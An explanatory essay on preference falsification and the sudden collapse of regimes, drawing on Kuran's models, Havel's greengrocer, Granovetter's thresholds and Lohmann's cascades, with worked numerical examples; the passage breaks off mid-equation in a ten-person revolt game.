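# Preference falsification and the sudden collapse of regimes that seemed accepted

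## What it means to hide opposition to a ruler

Preference falsification means expressing a preference that differs from one's real one because of perceived social or political pressure. People do it in offices and at dinner parties, but social scientists have used the idea mainly to explain sudden revolutions. A government can look secure to its subjects, its enemies and its own leaders, then fall within weeks, and afterwards its fall seems inevitable. This pattern makes sense if much of the population had been hiding its dislike of the government, because observers could not have seen the extent of the opposition until it came into the open.

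In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) gathered evidence that three revolutions came as a surprise. On the eve of 1789, Louis XVI thought the French middle class, soon to be the main force in the revolt, was his strongest base of support. In the first days of 1917, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would die before the revolution came to Russia. Three days before the Romanov dynasty fell that February, the British ambassador reported some disorders to London, "but nothing serious".

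Iran was the most important case for Kuran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. The Soviet Union backed him until the last few weeks. In May 1978 the empress heard the name of Ayatollah Khomeini, the cleric leading the revolution from exile, and asked who he was. Khomeini said in public that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would manage to contain the unrest. As late as December his lieutenants were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April.

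According to a *Foreign Policy* article excerpted in Berfrois' *The Greatest of Surprises*, almost no Western expert or official foresaw the Soviet collapse of 1991, and only one Soviet dissident did.

Kuran picked his three revolutions because they came as surprises, so they cannot show how common such surprises are. He accepted that some upheavals build slowly and in the open, as in a long civil war. He defined a revolution as a fundamental change in the social order that happens quickly through a massive shift in the political views people express, so his theory does not cover a coup in which one set of generals replaces another.

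A regime's fall looks inevitable afterward partly because people who had kept quiet begin to talk, and historians find grievances wherever they look. Kuran argued that a writer with a little imagination can then fit the story to almost any social theory, and that people tend to read later trends back into the past. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, he told Mounk that many other countries had the inequality and repression of Islam that people cite to explain Iran's revolution, but had no revolution themselves, which is a reason to distrust such explanations.

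The idea began as a theory about voting. In *Chameleon voters and public choice*, Kuran (1987) modelled people who vote in the open while pressure groups compete for their support. Each person weighs their private preference against social pressure and the satisfaction of being honest. In this model, a policy with few private supporters could win strong public support. Kuran turned to revolutions two years later, then to the events of 1989 in eastern Europe, and brought the work together in a 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*. In *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Eric Rasmusen (1996) described it as a book with one big idea that could be stated very concisely but needed a book's length for emphasis.

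### Private and public preferences

A person's private preference is what they would choose in a secret ballot. Their public preference is what they say or show when others can see. Preference falsification occurs when the public preference differs from the private one because of pressure the person perceives, even if that pressure is weaker than they think.

A "private" opinion need not be secret from everybody. *Modelling conditionally respected social norms* (Ross and Wang, 2025) treats "private" as an idealisation, since people who hide an opinion from the public often share it with intimates or a like-minded group. In practice, the contrast is between what the same person says to different audiences, such as at the kitchen table and at a party meeting.

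The definition of preference falsification also covers cases outside politics. Kuran's examples in the conversation with Mounk include a gay person who stays in the closet and a Jew in Spain five hundred years ago who poses as a Christian for fear of the Inquisition. Duffy and Lafky (2021), who take the term from Kuran, add a bar where everyone orders beer and everyone might secretly prefer a piña colada. Kuran insists that in all such cases lying burdens the liar, though how much varies from person to person. His account of revolution depends on that burden, because people who did not mind lying would have little reason to stop when honesty became safer.

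The most famous example of this behaviour is older than the term "preference falsification". In *The Power of the Powerless*, Václav Havel (1978), a Czech dissident who later became his country's president, imagined a greengrocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" in his window among the onions and carrots. Headquarters sent him the sign along with the vegetables. He puts it up because he has done so for years, because everyone does, and because refusing could bring trouble, not because he wants to tell passers-by about the unity of workers. Havel read the sign as the man's way of telling his superiors and possible informers that he does what they expect of him and should be left in peace.

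Havel then imagined that headquarters had sent the greengrocer a sign reading "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient". It would be true, and he would be ashamed to display it. He can display the official slogan without shame, because he can always ask what is wrong with workers uniting. Havel thought the purpose of ideology in such a system was to let people obey for low reasons without having to admit those reasons, even to themselves.

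Hardly anyone reads the sign. A woman who stopped at the window could say whether the shop had tomatoes, but probably not what the slogan was. But the same slogans hang in other shops, on lampposts and on notice boards. Together they form what Havel called a panorama, from which people learn what everyone else is doing and what they must do as well. Each shopkeeper who gives in and puts up the sign adds to the pressure on everyone else.

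If the greengrocer in Václav Havel's "The Power of the Powerless" stops displaying the party's slogans, he loses his post and is moved to the warehouse on lower pay. He can no longer expect a holiday in Bulgaria, and his children may not get into higher education. Most of the people who punish him don't believe in what they are doing, but they too have to show loyalty or fall under suspicion. Havel nevertheless thought that even one person's refusal was dangerous to the system, because it shows everyone else that a person can live without pretending to be loyal.

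Havel's greengrocer is fictional, so he illustrates a mechanism but is not evidence for it. It is also unclear at first whether he is hiding opposition, because Havel describes him as indifferent to the content of the slogan. By the test of the secret ballot, he falsifies his preference only if he would choose against the government when alone in the voting booth. The sign shows only that he obeys, and the reader learns that he had something to hide only when Havel imagines him rebelling and saying what he really thinks at political meetings.

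### Why people obey

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) wrote that people obey for reasons ranging from simple habit to the purely rational calculation of advantage. He thought that stable rule normally also requires people to see it as legitimate, meaning that they think the ruler has a right to command. But he acknowledged that whole groups may pretend to be loyal out of opportunism, and that people may submit out of weakness because they see no acceptable alternative.

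Gene Sharp, the American theorist of nonviolent resistance, gave several reasons why people obey rulers. Brian Martin lists them in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* as habit, fear of sanctions, moral obligation, self-interest, psychological identification with the ruler, indifference and lack of self-confidence. In *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, the political scientist Xavier Marquez (2015) argues that researchers should drop the word "legitimacy" and describe the particular mechanisms that produce obedience in each setting.

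Five reasons for hiding opposition matter most, because each implies something different about what a person wants and what they might do when others begin to protest.

| Why the person obeys | Likely choice in a secret ballot | Likely response when others dissent openly |
|---|---|---|
| Real support | For the ruler | Stays loyal, perhaps at some risk |
| Fear of punishment | Against the ruler | May join once numbers make punishment less likely |
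| Payment, such as a job or a pension | Could go either way | Stays while the ruler looks able to keep paying |
| Habit | Often no settled view | Hard to predict; may follow whatever becomes normal |
| Belief that nothing can change | Against the ruler | May join once change looks possible |

All five people look the same from the street because each has the sign in the window. An observer will miss a revolution that is close if he takes every sign for support, or keep predicting revolutions that never come if he takes them all for fear. Most real people also have several reasons for displaying the sign. The greengrocer does it out of habit and fear, and to protect his salary as a manager.

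The reasons can also change over time. Drawing on Kuran's work, Ross and Wang write that people who keep expressing a false preference sometimes come to hold it, which ends the discomfort of pretending. Their opposition is then gone rather than hidden, and a ruler who once relied on fear now has some real supporters.

### Silence, and mistaken beliefs about other people

Someone who dislikes the ruler can also say nothing. This is self-censorship, which differs from preference falsification, or giving a false opinion. In an interview for Hidden Brain's *A Conspiracy of Silence*, Kuran called falsification a form of lying that aims to manipulate what others believe about one's motives. Falsification makes opposition harder to detect than silence does, because an observer can at least notice a bare shop window or an unanswered question, while a successful lie gives no sign that anything is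 hidden.

Rulers can partly determine whether opponents stay silent or feign support, because frequent demands for displays of loyalty make silence conspicuous. Havel thought people could get by if they merely tolerated the official falsehoods in silence, but the greengrocer he describes has little chance to do so. He has to vote the right way at trade union meetings and turn out for elections, and he has even signed the "anti-Charter", the regime's answer to the human rights petition Charter 77.

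Pluralistic ignorance, a separate concept, is a state in which most people privately reject something but wrongly believe that most others accept it. The psychologist Floyd Allport described the error in 1924, and he and his student Daniel Katz named it in 1931. Dale Miller recounts one of Katz's findings in a review of the research, *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023). Most White members of college fraternities told Katz that they had no objection to admitting racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to exclude them. The students who favoured admission wrongly believed that they were in the minority.

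Preference falsification by individuals often causes pluralistic ignorance, a group's mistake about its own opinions, because people who all hide the same opinion mislead one another. But either can exist without the other. In a country where everyone knew that everyone hated the ruler, but the police shot demonstrators, people would all hide their opposition without being mistaken about one another. They would learn nothing new from an honest opinion poll, and they would still have no assurance that others would act.

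Ross and Wang describe the opposite case. They use "pluralistic ignorance" in the broader sense usual in psychology, which covers any shared misjudgement of one's peers. College students overestimate how much other students drink, and some drink more to keep up. They are wrong about each other, but nobody has called on them to praise heavy drinking, and many may have no opinion about it to hide.

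Ross and Wang also think that norms resting on preference falsification tend to collapse suddenly, while mere pluralistic ignorance usually fades slowly as people get better information. This expectation is reasonable, but speed is a weak test of which one was present. Ross and Wang observe that researchers tend to explain fast changes by preference falsification, so the speed of a collapse is not independent evidence that people had been hiding their views.

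### Three questions for the evidence

The claim that a regime will fall because its people secretly hate it bundles together three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Is opposition hidden? That is, do many people privately reject a ruler whom they publicly support or tolerate?
2. Would it spread? If some people dissented openly, would others follow them?
3. Would its spread remove the ruler?

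Hidden opposition does not always spread into open protest. As Kuran told Mounk, the first critic of a regime cannot know whether a second will follow, and the second cannot know about a third. If there is no fourth, the police arrest three people and the protest ends. Mounk added that a society may avoid revolution while a less discontented one does not, depending on how many others each person needs to see speak out before doing so. Some famous failures of foresight were failures to predict this spread. In September 1977, the CIA's analysts knew that Iranians were demonstrating but took the demonstrations for minor disturbances that the Shah's police could handle.

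Kuran's theory largely assumes that public opposition can remove a ruler. In his 1989 model, the balance of power between government and opposition depends on the views people express in public, and a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, gave a reason to believe something like this. He argued that rulers have no power of their own and depend on the cooperation of workers, officials, police and soldiers, all of whom can withdraw it. But he added that the refusal has to be widespread and continue despite repression, and that people with no independent organisations are usually incapable of it.

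Weber had described a ruler against whom those conditions would be hard to meet. The ruler's guards and officials share his interests, his subjects are helpless, and he is so secure that he can drop even the pretence of a right to rule. Such a ruler might survive the discovery that nearly everyone opposes him. Many people in early 1917 thought that the Tsar was in roughly this position. They knew about the discontent from years of strikes and peasant uprisings, but they believed that the army was loyal and that no revolution could succeed without it. They were wrong about the soldiers, and knowing more about what civilians privately thought would not have corrected that mistake.

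## How thresholds turn a small protest into a collapse

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others they must see acting before they join. At that point, the person begins to see the benefits of joining as greater than the drawbacks. In a riot, his main example, each rioter's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. Someone with little to lose may have a threshold of zero and riot alone, while a respectable citizen may wait until 80 or 90 percent of the group has joined.

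### A crowd of one hundred

Suppose 100 people are standing in a square. One has a threshold of 0, one of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window. The person at 1 now sees one rioter and joins. Two rioters are enough for the person at 2, and the riot grows one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

The outcome changes if the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2. The first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody joins, because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. The replacement raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51, but it reduces the number of rioters from 100 to 1. Granovetter imagined that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens in the second.

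Macy and Evtushenko (2020) give the general condition in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. In a group of N people, a cascade reaches everyone only if, for every number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people have thresholds of L or less. It stops at the lowest L for which this fails. In the first crowd, L + 1 people always have thresholds of L or less, so everyone joins the riot. In the second, only one person has a threshold of 1 or less, so the riot stops at one person.

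By the same rule, a crowd can badly want to act and do nothing. If all 100 people have a threshold of 1, each would join the moment anyone else moved, but nobody will move first. (A little random behaviour can get such a crowd started, as Macy and Evtushenko found in simulations.)

Granovetter wrote the process as an equation, r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]. Here r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower. If 60 percent are rioting now, everyone with a threshold of 60 percent or less will be rioting a moment later. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

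The even spacing of thresholds in the first crowd is artificial, so he also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25 and varying standard deviations. When the standard deviation is small, very few people have thresholds near zero, and the riot stalls early. As it increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. The average person is no more willing to riot than before, but there are now just enough people with low thresholds for the riot to grow until it draws in the large group with thresholds near the average.

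Luck also affects whether a riot spreads. If a city's thresholds follow the even pattern and 100 residents gather at random, the chance that nobody in the crowd has a threshold of 0 is 37 percent. The chance that exactly one person does but nobody has a threshold of 1 is another 14 percent. So more than half of such crowds produce at most one rioter, even though the city as a whole has the distribution that leads to a full riot. A protest that fails to grow is therefore poor evidence that the public is content, and a city that riots is not necessarily angrier than one that stays quiet.

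People also pay more attention to some rioters than to others. In Granovetter's example, someone with a threshold of 50 percent would stay out of a riot involving 48 people in a crowd of 100. But if 20 of the 100 are friends, 15 of them are rioting, and each friend counts double, the riot seems to involve 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins. Friendship can also keep a riot from spreading. When Granovetter and his co-workers added friendships to a simulation of the crowd with evenly spread thresholds, the most common result under most settings was one rioter, so the cascade to 100 is fragile.

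A threshold describes what someone will do, which may have little to do with what they want. Granovetter cited interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think it right to steal cars and did not much want to. None could admit this without losing face, so they stole cars together. A cascade can therefore lead a group to do something most of its members dislike, or to stop doing it. Distinguishing these cases requires a theory that separates what people want from the pressure on them.

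### Reputation and integrity

Kuran's 1989 model separates private preferences from public ones. He placed every possible political order on a line from 0 to 1, with the government at 0 and the opposition at 1. Each person outside the two leaderships has a private preference, x, somewhere on the line, and shows a public preference, y.

The payoff from a public stance has two parts, reputation and integrity. Reputation covers the rewards and punishments that come from being known to hold the stance. A government supporter receives f(s), where s is the share of the public openly on the government's side, and an opposition supporter receives F(S), where S is the opposition's share. Each reward grows as its camp grows, because members give one another company, protection and a sense of importance. Integrity is highest when the public stance, y, equals the private preference, x, and falls as the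 two move apart.

Someone who takes a stand between the two parties gets no reputational reward from either. Kuran assumed that this is never worth it, which leaves everyone with two options. If a person expects the opposition's share to be Se, and N is the value of integrity, the payoffs are:

- for supporting the government, f(1 − Se) + N(1 − x);
- for supporting the opposition, F(Se) + N(x).

Setting the two equal gives the private preference at which a person is indifferent, which Kuran called the threshold function, x(Se). People whose private preferences lie above it publicly support the opposition, and those below it support the government. The function slopes downward because the larger the opposition seems, the less someone needs to dislike the government before publicly siding against it.

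In the simplest case, integrity rises in a straight line at rate n, and the dividing line is 0.5 + A/(2n), where A is the government's reputational advantage. If the camps offer equal rewards, the dividing line is 0.5 and people openly support whichever side they privately prefer. If A is 0.6n, the dividing line is 0.8, and everyone between 0.5 and 0.8 prefers the opposition but publicly backs the government. Once A exceeds n, even a person at 1, who agrees with the opposition completely, publicly backs the government.

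Unlike an earlier model by the economist Gordon Tullock, Kuran's model includes integrity. In Tullock's model, people join whichever side benefits them more, so all of the Shah's supporters should have switched at the same moment. Kuran pointed out that they left at different times and that some held out at great risk even after the Shah had fallen. In Kuran's model, the people who privately like the Shah most leave last because they find it hardest to pretend to support the opposition.

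Neither payoff includes the benefit of living under a better government. Kuran left it out because one person's stance has almost no effect on who rules. This avoids an old puzzle. If everyone benefits from a revolution whether or not they took part, a rational person stays home and lets others take the risk. Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024) review this puzzle in *Revolutions and rational choice*.

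But people may not think this way. Courtois and colleagues cite studies of the demonstration in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, which found that East Germans believed their own participation could have a significant effect. They may have been wrong, but a mistaken belief can still bring people onto the street. Adding this belief to the model would lower many people's thresholds but leave the chain reaction in place.

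### Three governments with unanimous support

The last ingredient is the distribution of private preferences. Kuran wrote g(x) for the share of the public whose private preferences are above x, counting influential people more heavily. The opposition's actual share is then

S = g(x(Se)).

The formula starts with the share of opposition that people expect. The threshold function converts that share into a cutoff, and g gives the share of people above the cutoff, which is the actual opposition. An equilibrium occurs when the expected and actual shares match. The formula has the same form as Granovetter's equation, except that his rioters respond to the rioters they can see and Kuran's citizens respond to the opposition they expect.

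In the first of Kuran's several versions of one society, the government is secure. If people expected 70 percent to oppose it, only those with private preferences above 0.5 would openly do so, and they make up just 20 percent of the society. People would see that they had overestimated the opposition and lower their expectations, and even fewer would then be willing to oppose the government. This would continue until open opposition reached zero, the only equilibrium.

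In the second version, private preferences have moved toward the opposition, perhaps because of an economic slump or because people have seen on television how others live. There are now stable equilibria at 0 and 0.8, and an unstable one at 0.5. Everyone still supports the government in public. But if people came to expect more than half of the public to oppose it, the opposition would grow to 80 percent.

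In the third, the reputational payoffs have shifted as well. A foreign backer might have given the opposition money to reward its supporters. The stable equilibria are now at 0 and 1, and the unstable one has dropped to 0.2. If people expect 15 percent to oppose the government, fewer than 15 percent find it worthwhile, and expectations fall back to zero. If they expect 25 percent, more than 25 percent oppose it. People with private preferences near 1 move first, which makes opposition safer for those slightly less hostile to the government, and so on until everyone supports the opposition.

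Kuran's measure of "revolutionary potential" combines the size of the possible collapse with the difficulty of starting it. It is the distance from the present equilibrium to the other stable one, minus the distance from the present equilibrium to the unstable one, divided by the largest possible change (here, 1).

| Version of the society | Public support for the government | Expected opposition needed to start a collapse | Where the collapse ends | Revolutionary potential |
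|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 100% | No level is enough | No collapse | 0 |
| More private discontent | 100% | Over 50% | 80% opposition | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Discontent, and a better-rewarded opposition | 100% | Over 20% | 100% opposition | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |

An observer who could see only public behaviour could not tell which of these societies he was in. Kuran and Romero (2019) argue in *The Logic of Revolutions* that revolutions are hard to foresee because much of what decides whether a person will join a protest is unobservable.

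Different societies can have the same score. A society where opposition would rise to 1, but only if expected opposition passed 0.7, would also score 0.3. Its government would be harder to topple than the one in the second row of the table, but would lose all public support if it fell.

A regime can fall suddenly without a sudden cause. *Coupled catastrophes* (Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza, 2018) shows that Kuran's model has the same mathematical structure as models of many other tipping points, including collapsing fish stocks and currency crises. In these models, a slow change barely affects the visible state of the system until its equilibrium disappears and the system jumps to another. Reversing the slow change does not immediately bring the system back, because the new equilibrium is also stable. To regain supporters lost this way, a government would have to become considerably more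 attractive, or more frightening, than it was on the day it fell.

Kuran hoped that pollsters might one day track revolutionary potential, and thought that work at the Allensbach Institute in Germany was promising. He also saw a problem with publishing the results, because announcing that a revolution was likely might start it or prompt the government to prevent it.

### What can start the collapse

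In Kuran's model, a rise in private discontent can prepare the way for a revolution but cannot start one. He quoted a Russian revolutionary journal: "No village has ever revolted merely because it was hungry." He illustrated the point with an even angrier version of the third society, in which a fifth of the public have private preferences of 1 and expected opposition of just over 15 percent would bring the government down. Nothing happens, because even these people lose more by speaking out alone than they gain from honesty.

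The historical record gives this some support. Kuran cited a study by David Snyder and Charles Tilly that found no correlation between hardship and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. He also noted that if the discontent caused by industrial capitalism led to revolution, communists should have taken power in Europe's early industrial countries before they did in backward Russia. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, reached a related result with a different model, in which the public learns how unpopular the government is from violence by a small vanguard. The model has two equilibria, and in one of them revolution never occurs.

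Still, Kuran's claim depends on there being no open opposition. If a few people are already dissenting, growing discontent can bring out a few more, who can bring out others, so discontent alone could push a society past its tipping point. Brummitt and colleagues list a shift in private preferences as one of two ways the model can tip. Since most real governments have at least some open critics, it seems too strong to say that discontent never starts a revolution. The model supports the weaker claim that discontent can grow for a long time with little visible effect.

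A jump in the amount of opposition people expect can directly start a collapse. In the third society, this could happen if something convinced people that more than a fifth of them were ready to oppose the government, even if they disliked it no more than before. The same news would not start a collapse in the secure society, where no expectation of opposition, however high, can sustain itself.

The other is a change in the rewards and punishments. If the government becomes less able or willing to punish dissent, the dividing line moves down, and the equilibrium at zero can disappear. Kuran thought this explained much of what happened in France and Iran. Louis XVI and his officials had lost the will to repress. The Shah, hoping to head off criticism from Jimmy Carter's human rights campaign, gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians in military courts. These reforms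 were popular, but they also made it safer to oppose him. He then wavered over using force against the crowds.

Weaker repression does not guarantee a revolution either. Kuran considered a case in which the payoffs shift sharply toward the opposition but private preferences stay as they were in the secure society. Open opposition rises from zero to 5 percent. It stops there, even though 100 percent is also a stable equilibrium, because too few of the remaining people dislike the government enough to join next.

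Opposition leaders can work on all of these factors at once. They can persuade people that the government is bad, reward those who join, and convince everyone that the opposition is larger than it looks. In Iran, Khomeini organised strikes and demonstrations largely to convince people of the opposition's size. According to Kuran, a leader can do this without knowing how private preferences are distributed. Like someone launching a new product, he needs only a sense that there is demand, and he finds out how much as he goes.

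None of this explains why the first person acts, which Courtois and colleagues consider the main gap in Kuran's theory. In later work, Kuran suggested that some people overestimate their own influence and expect others to follow them, and that some feel a moral duty to act whatever the consequences. Courtois and colleagues argue that people who have no idea what others think cannot expect to set off a cascade, and that people willing to sacrifice themselves should not have to wait for a triggering event.

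The objection has some force, but Kuran's account of Petrograd in February 1917 suggests an answer. Rumours of a food shortage had people queuing in the streets. A large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers. Hundreds of off-duty soldiers were outdoors looking for something to do, and women left their factories early to march for Women's Day. Most of these people had not come out to overthrow the Tsar, yet the dynasty fell within four days. A crowd had already formed by the time anyone had to decide whether to join a revolt, so nobody had needed to be the first rebel.

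### Moderates who go first

Michaeli and Spiro (2017), in *The dynamics of revolutions*, point out that the people who hate a government most are often not the first to oppose it, although Kuran's two-option model also implies that they will be. Moderate liberals and moderate conservatives began the Egyptian protests of 2011, and President Mubarak's harshest critics, the Muslim Brotherhood and the Salafis, were the last to join. In several of the communist countries, moderates or party insiders were the first to oppose the government.

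Michaeli and Spiro therefore let people choose how far to dissent. Each person weighs the discomfort of straying from their own view against a punishment that increases with their distance from the government's policy. A simple version of their model shows how moderates can be the first to dissent. Let d be the distance between a person's private view and the government's policy. Suppose that the discomfort of staying silent is the square root of d, so that even a small lie hurts, while the punishment for speaking honestly is K times d, where K is the government's strength. People then speak honestly when d is less than 1/K². With K at 2, only people within 0.25 of the government's position speak up. Their dissent weakens the government, and when K has fallen to 1.25, everyone within 0.64 speaks up, including some of the more extreme opponents.

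If small lies bother people little and large ones a great deal, the order reverses and the extremists lead, as Michaeli and Spiro think they did in Iran. In both cases they chose historical episodes that illustrate the theory, so the match doesn't test it. The Egyptian case still shows that a government can't judge its safety by watching only its fiercest enemies.

Easing repression may make people like a government better and still lead more of them to oppose it, because doing so becomes much safer. Michaeli and Spiro therefore go too far when they write that, if people have only two options, unpopular policies can start a revolution and popular ones cannot, which would leave Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union unexplained. Kuran had already explained the Iranian revolution by the Shah's popular concessions.

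Kuran's use of a single political line is also a problem. He defended it by arguing that people often reduce politics to one dimension, such as left and right. But the marchers who shouted "Death to the Shah" included clerics, Westernised intellectuals, pro-Soviet communists, wealthy industrialists and women with and without the chador. A secular liberal who loathed both the Shah and theocracy has no obvious place on a line that runs from one to the other. Michaeli and Spiro keep the single line but put the government in the middle, so that it can face critics on both sides. This better fits the last years of the Soviet Union, when hardline communists thought Gorbachev's reforms went too far and Boris Yeltsin thought they did not go far enough.

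### Concessions and soldiers

A government facing a cascade could try to save itself by adopting the opposition's programme. Kuran excluded this from his model by assuming that both sides' positions were fixed, and he defended the assumption with the example of the Shah of Iran. As the demonstrations grew in 1978, the Shah abolished the Women's Ministry and jailed some of his own former ministers, but this did not help. Nobody would have believed him if he had suddenly promised to govern by fundamentalist Islam, his generals and family would not have agreed in time, and there were some things he would probably not have done even to keep his throne.

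These reasons apply to a government that has only weeks to respond, so assuming fixed positions is a fair approximation during a collapse but a poor one for the years before it. Governments with more warning have done better at changing position. Courtois and colleagues note that the historian Timothy Garton Ash called the changes in Poland and Hungary in 1989 a "refolution", because they came partly from reforms that the communist governments had begun themselves. They also describe Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that wealthy elites have extended the vote to the poor to prevent revolutions.

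The model's most important assumption is that public opinion, weighted by each person's influence, determines who rules. In Kuran's version, the opposition dominates the government once its weighted share of public opinion exceeds one half, so a small but influential part of the population can carry out a revolution.

The same arithmetic allows the opposite result. If soldiers and police held 60 percent of the weight, the opposition's share would stop at 40 percent even if every civilian joined it. Kuran treated each individual's weight as small, but soldiers share commanders, barracks and pay, and may all stay loyal together. Courtois and colleagues observe that sociologists of revolution pay close attention to the state's military and financial capacity and to whether its elites will defend it. This model can represent those factors only through the weights, which are fixed in advance.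 It can show that hidden opposition would spread through a whole population without showing that the ruler would then have to leave.

Khomeini seems to have understood the problem. The Shah had an army of 700,000, and Khomeini told his followers that the soldiers were their brothers and should not be fired on, even if they fired first. "Do not attack the army in its breast, but in its heart," he said. In Petrograd, the Tsar's regular guard regiments were away at the front and had been replaced by raw recruits. Kuran considered this a grave error by the authorities, because the recruits were closer to the mood of the city and their units disintegrated when they met the crowds.

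### Why hindsight finds causes everywhere

If small accidents can bring down a brittle government, histories of revolutions should mention more of them than they do. Kuran blamed two mental shortcuts that psychologists had studied. People give more weight to information that comes to mind easily, and after a revolution any evidence of earlier trouble is easy to notice. They also expect causes to resemble their effects, so they look for something bigger than a ruler's misjudgement or a bread queue to explain the end of a dynasty.

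Marxist historians of 1917 have pointed to the strikes of the preceding decades as a sign of growing discontent. Kuran replied that strikes had been far less common in the decade before the revolution than in the previous decade, and that the war had produced a wave of patriotic support for the Tsar. Other writers have traced the Iranian revolution to disappointment over falling oil revenue after 1975. But some groups in Iran had felt deprived throughout the 1960s and 1970s, and the economic shocks of the 1970s hurt people badly in Turkey, Brazil and India without causing revolutions.

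In experiments that Kuran cites, people who had learned how an event turned out overestimated how well they would have predicted it and how well others could have. Teaching people about this bias reduced it but did not eliminate it.

What witnesses say after a revolution is also unreliable, because people benefit from claiming they had always opposed the old government. When the Shah founded a new party called Rastakhiz in the mid-1970s, most politically significant Iranians rushed to join, and many said after the revolution that they had privately resented it. This is some of Kuran's best evidence of preference falsification in Iran, but he admitted in a footnote that people who had served a fallen government had strong reasons to say so. Probably some were telling the truth and others were falsifying their preferences in the opposite direction.

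The new rulers also cannot tell who really supports them. Even when everyone publicly supports the revolution, some people have private preferences close to 0 and would go back to supporting the old government if it were safe. Kuran thought this helped explain why revolutionary governments turn on people who fought for them. Iran's new government executed or imprisoned thousands who had risked their lives demonstrating against the Shah, and kept the universities closed for two years while professors rewrote their courses. Ordinary power struggles could also explain much of this, but the new rulers had just seen how quickly a government could lose its apparent support.

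Kuran admired Alexis de Tocqueville's 1856 history of the French Revolution for its precautions against hindsight. Tocqueville relied almost entirely on documents from before 1789, such as the minutes of provincial assemblies and confidential government files. He reported that Frenchmen of all backgrounds had tried to hide what they used to think. Even so, he concluded that "chance played no part whatever in the outbreak of the revolution".

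## What protests reveal to onlookers, and what simulations add

In Kuran's model, people join a protest because a larger crowd makes honesty safer, even if the crowd teaches them nothing about the government. Lohmann (1994) gave a different reason for joining. She interpreted 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991 as an informational cascade, in which the marches made public some of the hidden information about how bad the East German regime was.

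### What a crowd tells the people watching it

Citizens know how the government has treated them and a few people close to them, but not whether their experience is typical. Marching takes time and may be dangerous, so a march gives onlookers some evidence of how badly the government has treated the marchers.

How much onlookers learn from seeing protesters depends on who the protesters are. Suppose an onlooker thinks the government is equally likely to be rotten or tolerable. If it is rotten, 30 percent of moderate citizens have had experiences bad enough to make them march, and if it is tolerable, only 10 percent have. Radicals march either way, so the onlooker learns nothing from seeing one in the street. Seeing one moderate there raises the onlooker's estimate of the chance that the government is rotten from 50 to 75 percent.

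Suppose the onlooker knows ten moderates and expects about two of them to march. If three do, the chance that the government is rotten rises to 82 percent. If two do, it barely moves, to 55 percent. If only one does, it falls to 24 percent, even though someone marched. In Lohmann's theory, people therefore judge turnout against what they expected. A small protest can change many minds where nobody expected any protest, and a movement can collapse soon after an enormous march if turnout falls short of expectations.

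Bueno de Mesquita reached a similar result for violence by a small vanguard. More violence than people expected encourages the public to join, and less discourages them. Because onlookers give less weight to protest by radicals, governments also have a reason to describe all demonstrators as extremists, whoever they are.

In Kuran's account, people who join protests late have disliked the government all along and can now say so at less risk, whereas Lohmann argues that they have learned something that makes them think worse of it. If pollsters could question people in complete confidence during the protests, they would find private opinion turning against the government under Lohmann's account, but it could stay the same under Kuran's.

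Each theory also makes a prediction about the aftermath that the other does not. Kuran expects people who privately liked the old government to pretend that they had opposed it. Under Lohmann's theory they have no reason to pretend, but protests should fade once they reveal nothing new, and she found that the Leipzig demonstrations faded slowly as they became less informative. That is weak evidence for her account, because people also stop marching when they get what they want. Both processes could easily operate in the same crowd.

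### Obedience without lies

Information can keep people obedient as well as lead them to protest. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines an information cascade as a situation in which people do best to act the same way regardless of their private information.

Their basic example is easy to apply to politics. People decide one after another whether to cooperate with a new government, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person sees what earlier people did and also has their own experience of the government, which correctly indicates which it is two times in three. Ann has a good experience and cooperates. Bob then cooperates too. He would certainly do so after a good experience, but he might also do so after a bad one, because it would leave him undecided.

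Carol has a bad experience, but two people cooperated before her. Given both facts, the government is still 56 percent likely to be good, so she cooperates. She would have cooperated whatever her experience had been, so the next person learns nothing from her choice. If the millionth person has a bad experience, she is exactly as unsure as Carol was, even though she has watched nearly a million people cooperate.

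This obedience is fragile. If everyone heard one more piece of bad news, as reliable as a single person's experience, the figure would drop from 56 percent to 38, and people with bad experiences would begin to refuse. Yet nobody in the example falsified a preference. Carol would have chosen the government in a secret ballot. A regime can therefore collapse suddenly with little hidden opposition beforehand if its subjects were never very sure of it and relied on one another's judgment.

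### A revolt among ten people

*Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) uses a game to show that the same group of people could either stay quiet or revolt. In the game, a revolt among ten people succeeds if at least three join. Success gives everyone a payoff of 1, including those who stay at home. Joining reduces a person's payoff by an amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each person knows only their own amount.

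One person's choice changes the result only if exactly two of the other nine join. So a person should join if the chance of that is greater than their cost. If everyone joins when their cost is below some cutoff c, each of the others joins with probability c, and the chance that exactly two of them do is 36c²(1 − c)⁷. Someone whose cost is right at the cutoff is indifferent, which gives

36c²(1 − c)⁷ = c.

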